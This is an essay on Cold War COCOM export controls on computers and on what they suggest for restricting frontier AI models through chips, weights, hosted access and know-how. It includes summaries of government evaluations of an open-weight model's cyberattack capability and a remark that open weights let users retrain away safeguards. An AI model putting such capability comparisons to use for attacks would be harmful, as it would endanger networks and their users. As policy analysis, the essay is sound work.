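# Cold War Controls on Computer Exports and Their Lessons for Restricting Frontier AI Models

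## What COCOM was, and what it means to restrict a frontier model

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, was an informal committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. The members kept common lists of goods that their firms could not sell to the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe or China without a government license. The lists covered arms and many civilian products that an army could also use. They included computers from 1958, and by the 1970s computers made up most of the committee's special cases by value.

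In 2022 the United States began using export controls to restrict the chips on which developers train AI models. In June 2026 it also restricted two frontier models for less than three weeks. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Whether the Cold War computer controls hold any lessons for such models depends first on what COCOM was and what parts of a model a government can restrict.

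### A committee without a treaty

*Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) traces COCOM to postwar talks between the United States, Britain and France. By 1948 the United States was recruiting other West European governments, and the Berlin crisis, the first Soviet atomic test and the founding of the People's Republic of China made the talks more urgent. The governments negotiated in secret because several doubted that the proposed embargo was legal and many worried about their neutrality. They had a framework by November 1949.

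COCOM opened on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing membership to 17. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria, Finland and Iceland stayed out. Sweden and Switzerland could supply some of the restricted goods, and they cooperated with COCOM informally and not very predictably.

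It is hard to say exactly what COCOM's members had promised one another. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written understanding had ever existed and thought a "gentlemen's agreement" was the most likely basis. COCOM was not based on a treaty or even an executive agreement, which a US president can make without the Senate. Members had no legal duty to attend or to follow the committee's decisions, and the committee could not punish anyone. Only a national government could prosecute a firm that broke the rules, under national law. If a government broke them, the others could complain through diplomats. A member could also invoke its national interest to go ahead with a sale that the committee had refused. One State Department official counted about twelve such cases in thirty years.

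COCOM's decisions were not binding, so its members made all of them unanimously, and a single objection could block another country's sale. A Consultative Group of ministers was supposed to set policy, but it soon stopped meeting. The work fell to mid-level diplomats and technical specialists, who met continuously in Paris.

COCOM worked out of public view and did not publish its list of controlled items. Readers could still reconstruct most of it, because some members published nearly identical national lists, and the American list marked the items that only the United States controlled, which could be subtracted. The secrecy was politically useful because open debate might have forced some governments to withdraw, either because voters objected or because the controls conflicted with their own laws. West German officials told the Office's researchers that a formal COCOM would probably collapse,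 since other members, especially France, would refuse to acknowledge it in public.

### The lists

COCOM kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Arms and fissile material caused little argument because their military purpose was plain. The arguments were about the industrial list, which held dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers.

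The members divided the industrial list into grades, according to how tightly they meant to hold each item:

- International List I was the embargo. Members agreed not to sell these items to communist countries unless the committee granted an exception.
- International List II set quantities. A member could license exports up to a fixed value or number of units, and needed an exception to go beyond it.
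- International List III allowed the sale, but the exporting government had to watch how the buyer used the item and report the sale to COCOM.

Most of the troublesome dual-use goods were on List I, whose ten groups ranged from metalworking machinery to rubber products. A firm that wanted to sell one of these embargoed goods had to go through its own government, which could ask the committee for an exception to allow a one-time sale. Representatives met every week to consider these requests, and each member government reviewed the case and recommended approval, partial approval or refusal.

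### Why computers were the hardest case

COCOM placed controls on computer sales in 1958, according to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025), a history based on archives in Asia, Europe and the United States. The military reasons were credible. Computing had helped the Manhattan Project build the atomic bomb and had helped calculate ballistic trajectories. Intelligence agencies used computers to break codes, and from the late 1950s the US Air Force's SAGE network used them to track approaching bombers.

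There were equally good civilian reasons for wanting computers. Chinese officials wanted foreign computers for weather forecasting, railway design and oil exploration, and hospitals elsewhere used them to process data for treating tumors. At a COCOM meeting in October 1968, the US delegation argued that members should sell China none of the computers on the list because they could improve the yield of nuclear warheads and the accuracy of missiles. A month later, the British delegate proposed looser controls on computers not intended for weapons or space work, citing growing demand for them in geological prospecting and population censuses. The Americans objected again on the same grounds. Both delegations had their facts right, since the same computers could be used for military and civilian work.

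An engineer can learn much about a jet engine's purpose by inspecting it, but a computer's use depends on the program its owner loads, and the owner can load a different one after the inspection. COCOM's members therefore could not sort computers into civilian and military kinds as they could trucks and tanks. They had to judge how powerful the machine was and whether to believe what the buyer said about its use.

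Commercial interests conflicted with caution, because Britain, France and Japan were each building up a computer industry and wanted customers for it, including China. This conflict continued after the Cold War. In *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, a study of Clinton-era policy, Johnston attributed the difficulty of controlling powerful computers to the same combination of high profits and many military applications.

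Computers came to occupy much of the committee's time. COCOM approved $21 million of computer exceptions in 1971 and $168 million in 1977, according to a US presidential report cited by the Office of Technology Assessment. In each year from 1974, computers made up more than half of all approved exceptions by value. American firms were the preferred or only supplier of many of these machines, which helps explain why the United States, the member with the strictest reputation, also filed about half of all exception requests. Gong describes a "China differential" of 42 items on which COCOM treated China more harshly than the Soviet Union. By March 1975, the members had removed every item from that list except the computer.

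### What a government can restrict in a frontier model

Unlike a mainframe, a frontier model is not a single physical object, so a government that wants to keep such a model from a foreign buyer has to decide what to restrict: the chips, the model weights, access to the running model, or the knowledge of how to make another.

To train a model, a developer runs an enormous number of examples through it on thousands of specialized chips, gradually adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running together nonstop would need about 116 days.

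Of everything on the list, the chips most resemble the Cold War computer. Factories make them, airlines carry them, and a customs officer can open the box. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls on dual-use items, has been tightening controls on advanced chips since October 2022. But a customer can also rent a chip without ever touching it, by sending work over the internet to a data center in a third country. BIS moved against that in November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The stated aim, in the bureau's *BIS Issues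 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to bring the rules on remote use into line with those on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes them in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) as parameters that make the results of some operations count more heavily than others. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, given enough chips, and can retrain it for other purposes. The weights are stored as a file, which can be sent over a network without passing through customs. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a single large hard drive.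 Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft, and nobody can recall the stolen copy.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which other organizations can host and modify themselves, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights are public, a license requirement can no longer control who gets them. Within three days of unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run short of computing capacity, but it still planned to release the weights later that month, after which anyone with chips could serve the model.

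Most leading American developers keep their weights private and sell hosted access. The model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests over the network and receive only the answers, so nothing like a machine crosses the border. The seller can log every request and cut off an account after the sale, which in one respect gives it more control than a computer exporter had. To use that control selectively, however, it must know who its users are. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's hosted models, and Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

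Know-how is the hardest to stop at a border. Developers have learned which data to use, how to keep a months-long training run from failing, and what to try when it does. This knowledge spreads through papers, code, and people who change jobs. US law covers some of it through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. COCOM's members would have recognized the difficulty. By 1979, Congress wanted controls to shift from finished products toward know-how and key manufacturing equipment.

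BIS first tried to license model weights in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would deny license applications by default, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Officials warned in the rule that weights could easily end up abroad "due to their digital nature" (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025, in the policy database AGORA). Their guidelines for approved data centers required operators to limit how fast data could leave any interface through which someone might extract the weights. The guidelines did not restrict hosted access, and they exempted the intentional publication of weights. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the rule's entry for model weights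 from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In late 2026 a handful of firms in two countries make the leading models. The best-known closed models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Meta pioneered open-weight releases, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead them. They also report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. The open models are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by how long open models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 93 days, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed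 by 177.

### Timeline, 1949 to November 2026

*The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) covers the American side of this history from 1949 to 1989, and many of the Cold War entries below are based on it.

- 1949: Congress passes the Export Control Act, which continues export controls in peacetime. In November the Western governments settle COCOM's framework.
- 1 January 1950: COCOM begins work.
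- 1951: The Battle Act threatens to end US aid to countries that ship strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.
- 1957: COCOM drops the first "China differential", which dated from the Korean War.
- 1958: COCOM brings computers under control.
- 1969: The Export Administration Act tries to balance security against trade. Congress recommends for the first time that licensing officials consider foreign availability, meaning whether the target can get an equivalent item from a supplier outside the control. COCOM introduces the second China differential.
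- 1979: A new Export Administration Act endorses controls on know-how. In December the Soviet Union invades Afghanistan, and COCOM's members later agree to propose no more exceptions for it.
- 1982: Washington's restrictions on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline reach foreign firms that use American parts. Britain and France respond with laws that forbid their companies to comply.
- 1983: The diversion of American VAX computers toward the Soviet Union comes to light, one of the cases in ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.
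- 1987: News breaks that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools.
- 31 March 1994: COCOM disbands. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaces it in 1996.
- October 2022: BIS begins its expanding series of controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US export control on model weights.
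- May 2025: The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- 12 June 2026: The US government orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 30 June 2026: The Commerce Department lifts the order, as Xinhua reported in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: BIS's rule on remote access to chips takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

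## Choosing what to put on the list

### How an item got onto COCOM's list

COCOM's members revised the industrial list in reviews that were usually three or four years apart. They completed seven between 1954 and 1975 and were partway through another when *Multilateral Export Control Policy* described the procedure in 1979.

A government that wanted to add or delete an item had to submit its proposal at least four months before that review began. Other members could answer with counterproposals, preferably 45 to 60 days before the start. The members then worked in two rounds. They first drafted a list of everything they had agreed on, and if all of them accepted the draft, the new list took effect 60 days later. A government that wanted to change an item in the draft needed a second government to agree. Members could also suggest changes at this stage to make the items consistent.

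The unanimity rule made the list hard to change, since any one government could block adding or removing an item.

In Washington the State Department led the preparations, and Technical Task Groups drawn from several agencies did the analysis. They wrote a description of each item that a layman could follow and then worked through a set of questions:

- What are its military and civilian uses, and how much do they matter strategically?
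- Who can make it: American firms, firms in other COCOM countries, firms in neutral countries, or the communist countries themselves?
- Can governments control it in practice, or could a buyer easily substitute something else?
- How fast is technical progress changing what it can be used for?
- Could engineers reverse-engineer it, that is, work out from the finished product how to make it?
- What controls already cover its design and manufacture, and which critical technologies and "keystone equipment" are involved?

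Advisory committees that included industry members supplied some of the answers. A practical weakness was that most of this arrangement dissolved between reviews. The United States cared most about the list but was sometimes late with its positions.

What a control can do depends on who can make the item, which is the test of foreign availability. If only American firms make it, the United States can withhold it alone. If French or Japanese firms make it too, the United States needs COCOM. If a Swedish firm will sell it to Moscow, a COCOM embargo mostly costs COCOM's exporters a sale. If Soviet factories already make it in quantity, the embargo protects very little.

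Officials could also make the comparison and then ignore the result. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on keeping export controls on personal computers even though, in the *Economist*'s words, "they could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) cites the episode as an example of how politics keeps items on a list.

### What the item counts hide

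Two researchers estimated the length of the embargo list from published national lists, private interviews and other sources, and the Office of Technology Assessment printed their estimates. The list had 86 items in November 1949 and 285 by January 1952, during the Korean War. After the war the members cut it to 170, and by July 1958 it was down to 118. It then grew again to around 150 and stayed there, with 149 items in March 1976.

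The number of items on COCOM's list is a poor guide to how much trade it was stopping. The count fell by a third between March and July 1958, but in the same year COCOM brought computers under control, and these later dominated the committee's special cases.

An "item" was a category with a technical description, and one item could cover a whole class of machines above some level of performance. Members could free or embargo hundreds of products by changing a figure in the description, without altering the number of items. The US government said in 1978 that most changes in a review were of this kind, updating technical descriptions to keep up with progress. The estimates also cover only the embargo list, so an item that members moved to the list of quantity limits would have dropped out of the count without becoming free to sell.

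Removing items was harder than the steady totals suggest, partly because of the burden of proof. McLaughlin (1990), in *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R*, a Heritage Foundation paper, explained that under US law anyone who wanted a product taken off the list had to show that its technology would not strengthen the Soviet military. That is difficult for any useful machine. In June 1990 the House of Representatives voted 312 to 86 for a bill that would have reversed the burden. It would have required officials to empty the list, put back only the items they could justify, and repeat the process every two years.

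COCOM made a similar change that summer, after the Berlin Wall had fallen. On 1 July it deleted 30 of roughly 120 categories, including vacuum pumps and metal rolling mills, and its members agreed to write a new "core list" from scratch under eight headings, including computers. McLaughlin, who wanted the controls relaxed only slowly, still expected the new list to be shorter.

### Products or know-how

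Until the mid-1970s the argument was mostly about which products to list. In 1976 a Defense Department advisory panel led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, argued that the government should control technology instead of products. "Technology is not science and it is not products," the Bucy Report said. It defined technology as the specific know-how needed to define a product that meets a need, to design it and to manufacture it.

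The reasoning was sound. A Soviet ministry that bought a Western computer had one computer, which would age and need spare parts. If Soviet engineers learned how to run a modern chip plant, they could make as many computers as they liked and improve the design, and no Western government could take the knowledge back. The same reasoning supported looser controls on some products. If engineers could learn little about manufacturing from taking a machine apart, selling it gave away much less than teaching the buyer to build it.

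In the late 1970s, the Defense Department based a Militarily Critical Technologies List on the report. The list covered fifteen broad areas, including software, computer networking, sensors, advanced optics and underwater systems.

An official deciding whether to license a truck can ask whether the customer is an army or a farm. A method of making integrated circuits has both military and civilian uses, so keeping it from the army means keeping it from everyone. It is also hard to say what counts as know-how. The Bucy Report argued that even ordinary commercial use of computers deserved control, because it would improve the "cultural preparedness" of the Soviets to develop and exploit advanced technology.

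The new approach also did not replace the old one. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States pressed its COCOM partners for tighter limits on personal computers, including models in common commercial use, while also asking them to adopt broader controls on know-how. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the shift expanded American controls. The Bucy panel was probably right to target know-how, but know-how has no natural boundary.

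### Why lists grow

Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons for the growth of control lists, and the move to know-how is part of the first. COCOM tried to embargo military technology while allowing ordinary trade, but a country's civilian industry supports its army. Whenever the Soviet threat seemed to be rising, American officials argued for restricting the wider "war economy". China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to join civilian and military technology, is now grounds for the same argument.

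Governments also use controls to punish. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president restrict exports for foreign policy reasons, and Presidents Carter and Reagan did so over the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. American exporters complained of "light switch" diplomacy, and the other COCOM members objected to the committee's use as a political instrument. A government can also trade away a control it imposed for bargaining. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. By August it had allowed the sales again, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals.

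The remaining reason is domestic politics. Soviet units invaded Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western firms had helped to equip, and members of Congress publicized this. An official is more likely to face a hearing for removing an item that later turns up in a Soviet division than for leaving a harmless one on the list. The Biden administration promised a "small yard" of controlled technology behind a high fence. One of its former officials recalled, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard."

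The recent history in the same article suggests that officials also change controls to close loopholes, even without a crisis or pressure from a senator. In October 2023 the United States changed its performance limits for chips because industry had found ways around the old ones, and it extended license requirements to 43 more countries. In December 2024 it added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

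COCOM's list does not fit this account well. It shrank by more than half between 1952 and 1958, grew back from 118 items to about 150 by 1964, and was still about that long in 1976. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the overall trend was toward looser controls. The pressures that Lind and Mastanduno describe were strongest in Washington, and the American list was always longer than the common one. In COCOM, governments that wanted to trade could refuse an addition, and they pushed steadily for deletions. A list seems most likely to grow when one government writes it alone, which is how both governments that have tried to list AI models have done it.

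### Three attempts to control a model

Model weights do not fit neatly on either side of Bucy's distinction. They are a finished product, and they are a poor guide to building the next model because they do not reveal how the developer made this one. But a single exported set of weights can be used at every site that has the chips to run it, whereas an exported computer served only one site.

The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 listed model weights as a product and required a license for closed models based only on whether their training used more than 10^26 operations. Developers budget training compute in advance, so they could tell before training whether a model would be on the list. But the threshold did not measure what a model could do, so the list would have omitted a model below it that was unusually good at breaking into networks while including a mediocre one above it.

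The government never enforced the rule, so nobody found out how well this worked. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed it in November 2026 and, in the same document, tightened control of chips. Besides the new restrictions on data centers that serve Chinese companies, the bureau required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion, meaning that buyers would pass the chips on to forbidden users. In the terms of the old Technical Task Groups, the bureau stopped controlling the product but kept controlling the keystone equipment, in this case the chips.

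**China's draft catalogue.** China, by contrast, proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the proposal, Announcement No. 48, on 16 October 2026, with public comments due by 15 November. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The proposal excludes technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers.

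The numerical limits are in an annex. As Rong (2026), in *No Getting Away: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, reports them, a large model's core technology would need a license if it met any one of three conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute, the same figure as in the American rule;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capability among the top ten in the world.

The draft would also restrict models that provide services after training on what Chinese law calls "important data", and prohibit the export of those trained on "core data", whatever their size. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar* (2026) also gives the 2-trillion figure, and DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) likewise presents ranking as a main criterion.

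Agents have separate limits. By Rong's account, meeting any one of these is enough for restriction:

| Ability | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into 20 or more steps with at least 80% accuracy, and completes at least 90% of the subtasks |
| Working in teams | Runs 60 or more agents at once, in no more than twice the time a single agent takes, with at least 85% consistency |
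| Using tools | Handles 200 or more outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |

High-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work would move from the restricted list to the prohibited one.

The ranking condition is the most unusual of these. It needs no revision, because the top ten changes as new models are released. A model would drop off that part of the list once enough rivals had passed it, whereas COCOM's members had to negotiate similar deletions item by item. However, a company's legal duties could change because a competitor released a new model. The parameter limit measures only size, so it can miss a highly ranked model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the limit, but Rong still places it in the top ten.

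This list covers know-how in Bucy's sense. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) explained that it does not cover products made with a listed technology. The restrictions apply when listed technology moves from China to another country. Selling online access to a model through an app, a website or an API (the interface by which other software sends requests to a model) does not count as such a transfer. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad does, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic license.

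A company could also get an automatic license to publish a restricted model's weights, and publishing them would remove the model from the controls. Rong lists three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Only ERNIE 5.0 is closed and therefore cannot use the exemption for public technology.

This makes more sense as a way to stop foreigners from buying Chinese AI companies and their unpublished methods than as a way to keep capable models out of foreign hands. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, an agent developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing prohibited the deal in April 2026. The announcement requires companies to register an export before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign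 control. The requirement applies even while the list is a draft, and it covers exports already under way.

The ministry says the revision is routine and targets no country, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as part of the competition with Washington. With 40 proposed additions, it is much larger than the July 2025 revision, which made one addition, three removals and one change, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). This expansion after a disputed sale looks much like the growth that Lind and Mastanduno describe, though the ministry has promised to remove technologies as they become outdated.

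The drafting was quicker than a COCOM review. *What the "Chinese AI Ban" Is About* (2026), a sympathetic account from the state-media commentary outlet Yuyuan Tantian, reports that officials began in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part told the outlet that some of the AI criteria had changed within a few months to keep up with the industry. The account also reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement.

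When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models in June 2026, it used a letter to the company instead of a list. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it acted because Anthropic had said that a preview of its most advanced model could find critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own. The legal basis of such letters falls under the licensing of individual exports. As a way of choosing what to control, a letter has the great advantage of speed, whereas COCOM's members needed four months' notice just to start discussing an item.

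The disadvantages have the same cause. Without a published criterion, another developer with an equally capable model could not tell whether it would be next, and Anthropic could not tell what change to the models would end the restriction. Nobody had to compare the models publicly with foreign alternatives, or ask whether the control was feasible. It was not feasible, at least in the form ordered, because Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Customers in allied countries lost access without warning.

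| | What decides coverage | Hosted access | Published weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Closed weights; more than 10^26 training operations | Not restricted | Exempt | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| China's draft catalogue, October 2026 | Training data, compute, parameters or ranking; separate limits for agents | Exempt | Exempt once public; automatic license to publish | Open for comment until 15 November 2026; registration required in the meantime |
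| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Two models, by name | Restricted for all foreign nationals | Did not arise, since both models were closed | Lifted after 18 days |

### Kimi K3 and the foreign-availability test

On 23 July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published measurements of how well Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, could carry out cyberattacks compared with leading closed models. This kind of evidence is needed for a foreign-availability test. Moonshot was due to release the model's weights days later.

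Woodward and Rogoyski summarize two tests of Kimi K3. One used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24 percent. But it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten.

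Suppose Washington wants to keep a foreign hacking group from getting such abilities from an American model. Whether the group could get an equivalent elsewhere depends on which part of the model officials might list.

An American open-weight model no better than Kimi K3 fails the test. Once Moonshot publishes K3's weights, the group can use K3 instead, so listing the American model would handicap its developer without denying the group anything. The draft Chinese catalogue would not keep K3 from the group, because it exempts published weights.

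The **weights of a leading closed model** passed in July, at least for the hardest work. No open model could do what the closed ones did to V8. On the corporate network, the closed models' advantage was less secure than the scores suggest, because an attacker can try more than once. If Kimi K3 succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The best closed models had about the same chance in a single attempt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full attempt against a different simulated company at about £65. Real defenders might notice the first nine failures, and one success in ten is weak evidence for any rate, but an attacker with unlimited use of a weaker model can still partly make up for not having a better one.

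That pass was also unlikely to last. The same agency found that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on its simulated attack to completing more than half of it. By early December, Moonshot's newest model was 93 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure of general capability. A finding that no equivalent exists abroad would need checking every few months, whereas COCOM's members waited three or four years between reviews.

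The case for listing **hosted access** is weaker than the case for listing the weights. The evaluators switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but an ordinary customer uses the same models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. A hacking group therefore has to choose between a stronger model that may refuse its requests and Kimi K3, which is weaker but will not refuse. The evaluation did not measure the gap between those options, but it must be smaller than the published gap wherever the safeguards work.

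**Training know-how** is the hardest to judge. Moonshot has trained a model that comes fairly close to the American leaders, so the general knowledge is available in China. Some American methods may still be unknown there and may explain part of the gap on V8, but the gap could equally reflect fewer or weaker chips. The evaluators tested what the models could do, and two laboratories can reach the same score by different methods. The Technical Task Groups could ask whether a Swedish or Soviet factory was producing a given machine, but an official who wanted to list a training method would first have to learn about it from the American developer, and then find out whether a Chinese developer had already discovered it.

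## Setting a performance threshold and revising it

A control list that covers computers needs a performance threshold to distinguish a school's desktop from a weapons laboratory's mainframe. Officials have to decide how to measure performance and how high to set the threshold, and both decisions go out of date because the industry changes quickly.

### Reducing a computer to a number

COCOM at first limited computer exports by "processing data rate", roughly the number of bits a machine could process per second. Under a 1984 arrangement, the United States and Japan used a cruder method for the top machines, keeping a list of the ten or so fastest computers by name and coordinating their export.

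*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that the two governments did not publish the terms of that list. The Commerce Department told each manufacturer informally what counted as a supercomputer, and manufacturers came to feel that its decisions were arbitrary and that Japanese rivals were treated more leniently. In 1988 Congress required a published definition. The department proposed a threshold of 160 million floating-point operations a second, the peak speed of the 1970s Cray-1 supercomputer, and industry complained that this was too low.

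In June 1990 COCOM adopted a new measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP). Its unit was a million theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. (A limit of 2,000 MTOPS is two billion operations a second, and some sources write it that way.) The United States and Japan took up the measure in 1991 and replaced their list of names with a limit of 195 MTOPS. An official could work out a machine's rating from its specifications in three steps:

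1. For each processor, find the highest number of operations it could perform per second, R.
2. Multiply R by a factor for word length, the number of bits in each number the processor handles. The factor is L = 1/3 + W/96, where W is the word length. It equals 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit ones.
3. Add the processors together. If they share a memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others at three quarters, so CTP = R₁L₁ + 0.75 × (R₂L₂ + R₃L₃ + …). Processors joined by slower links count for less.

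A common chip in 1998 rated about 500 MTOPS. Sixteen sharing memory would have rated 500 + 15 × 375 = 6,125 MTOPS. Nineteen would have rated 7,250, just over the limit that then applied to civilian buyers in China.

COCOM's members deliberately left software out of the rating because they wanted a figure that suited any design and that nobody had to run a program to obtain. As a result, two machines with the same rating could perform very differently in practice. The rating ignored how much memory a machine had, and Goodman and colleagues cite a NASA test in which slightly over half the programs in a standard set were too big for any of the agency's workstations. The rating also ignored reliability, physical size and the speed of exchanging data with other equipment, all of which matter a great deal in an aircraft.

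Better software could also substitute for better hardware. In late 1990, the American military's communications network in the Gulf, which ran mostly on workstations rated at 20.8 and 53.3 MTOPS, was inadequate. By the ground attack in February 1991, engineers had improved the programs enough for the network to run efficiently on the same hardware.

The formula's most awkward omission was clustering. A buyer could connect a roomful of small computers that needed no license, and the formula had no way to rate the combined system. How much clustering helped depended on the task. Researchers once ran a weather model on up to 16 workstations of about 40 MTOPS each, joined by an ordinary office network. The workstations' ratings added up to more than the 500 MTOPS of a single Cray processor, but they took four times as long because the parts of a weather model constantly need results from one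 another. By contrast, a cluster is very good at trying out encryption keys, because each computer can test its own share without communicating with the rest.

### The gap between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues wanted a method for choosing the threshold that other people could check and repeat. They began with three premises behind any control on powerful computers:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need such computers.
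2. Some countries of concern have the scientists and the military means to work on those problems.
3. The computers have features that make control possible.

The control is unnecessary if either of the first two premises is false, and it will not work if the third is false. To test the premises, the researchers looked for a range of ratings in which all three held.

**The lower bound** is the rating of the most powerful computer that governments can no longer keep track of. To judge whether governments could track a machine, Goodman and colleagues considered its size and age, how many units the maker had sold, whether dealers sold it, the price of its cheapest version, and how easily an owner could upgrade it. A price of about half a million dollars mattered especially because many university and corporate departments could spend that much on their own authority.

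In mid-1995 the Challenge series from Silicon Graphics was among the machines that set the bound. The company had sold several thousand, many through third parties. A customer could buy a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and add processors later without telling anyone, so the researchers rated each machine by the performance of its largest configuration. They also assumed that a machine could no longer be controlled about two years after it first shipped, once a second-hand market had formed. By 1995 the best computers that Russia, China and India had built themselves were too slow to set the bound.

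This gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. The researchers expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

**The upper bound** came from military work. The researchers asked people who ran military programs how small a machine they could manage with, then looked up its rating. The answer often depended on how soon they needed results. A workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global weather model with points 120 km apart. A tactical forecast, with points 45 km apart, needed a machine above 10,000 MTOPS to be ready in time to be useful.

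One group of applications needed about 7,000 MTOPS or more and included developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images. Another needed about 10,000 or more and included military weather forecasting and defense against anti-ship missiles. A limit anywhere from 5,000 to 7,000 would give up control of very few applications beyond those already lost at the lower bound. A limit much above 7,000 would give up control of the first group for little commercial gain, since manufacturers had sold only a few dozen machines at that level worldwide.

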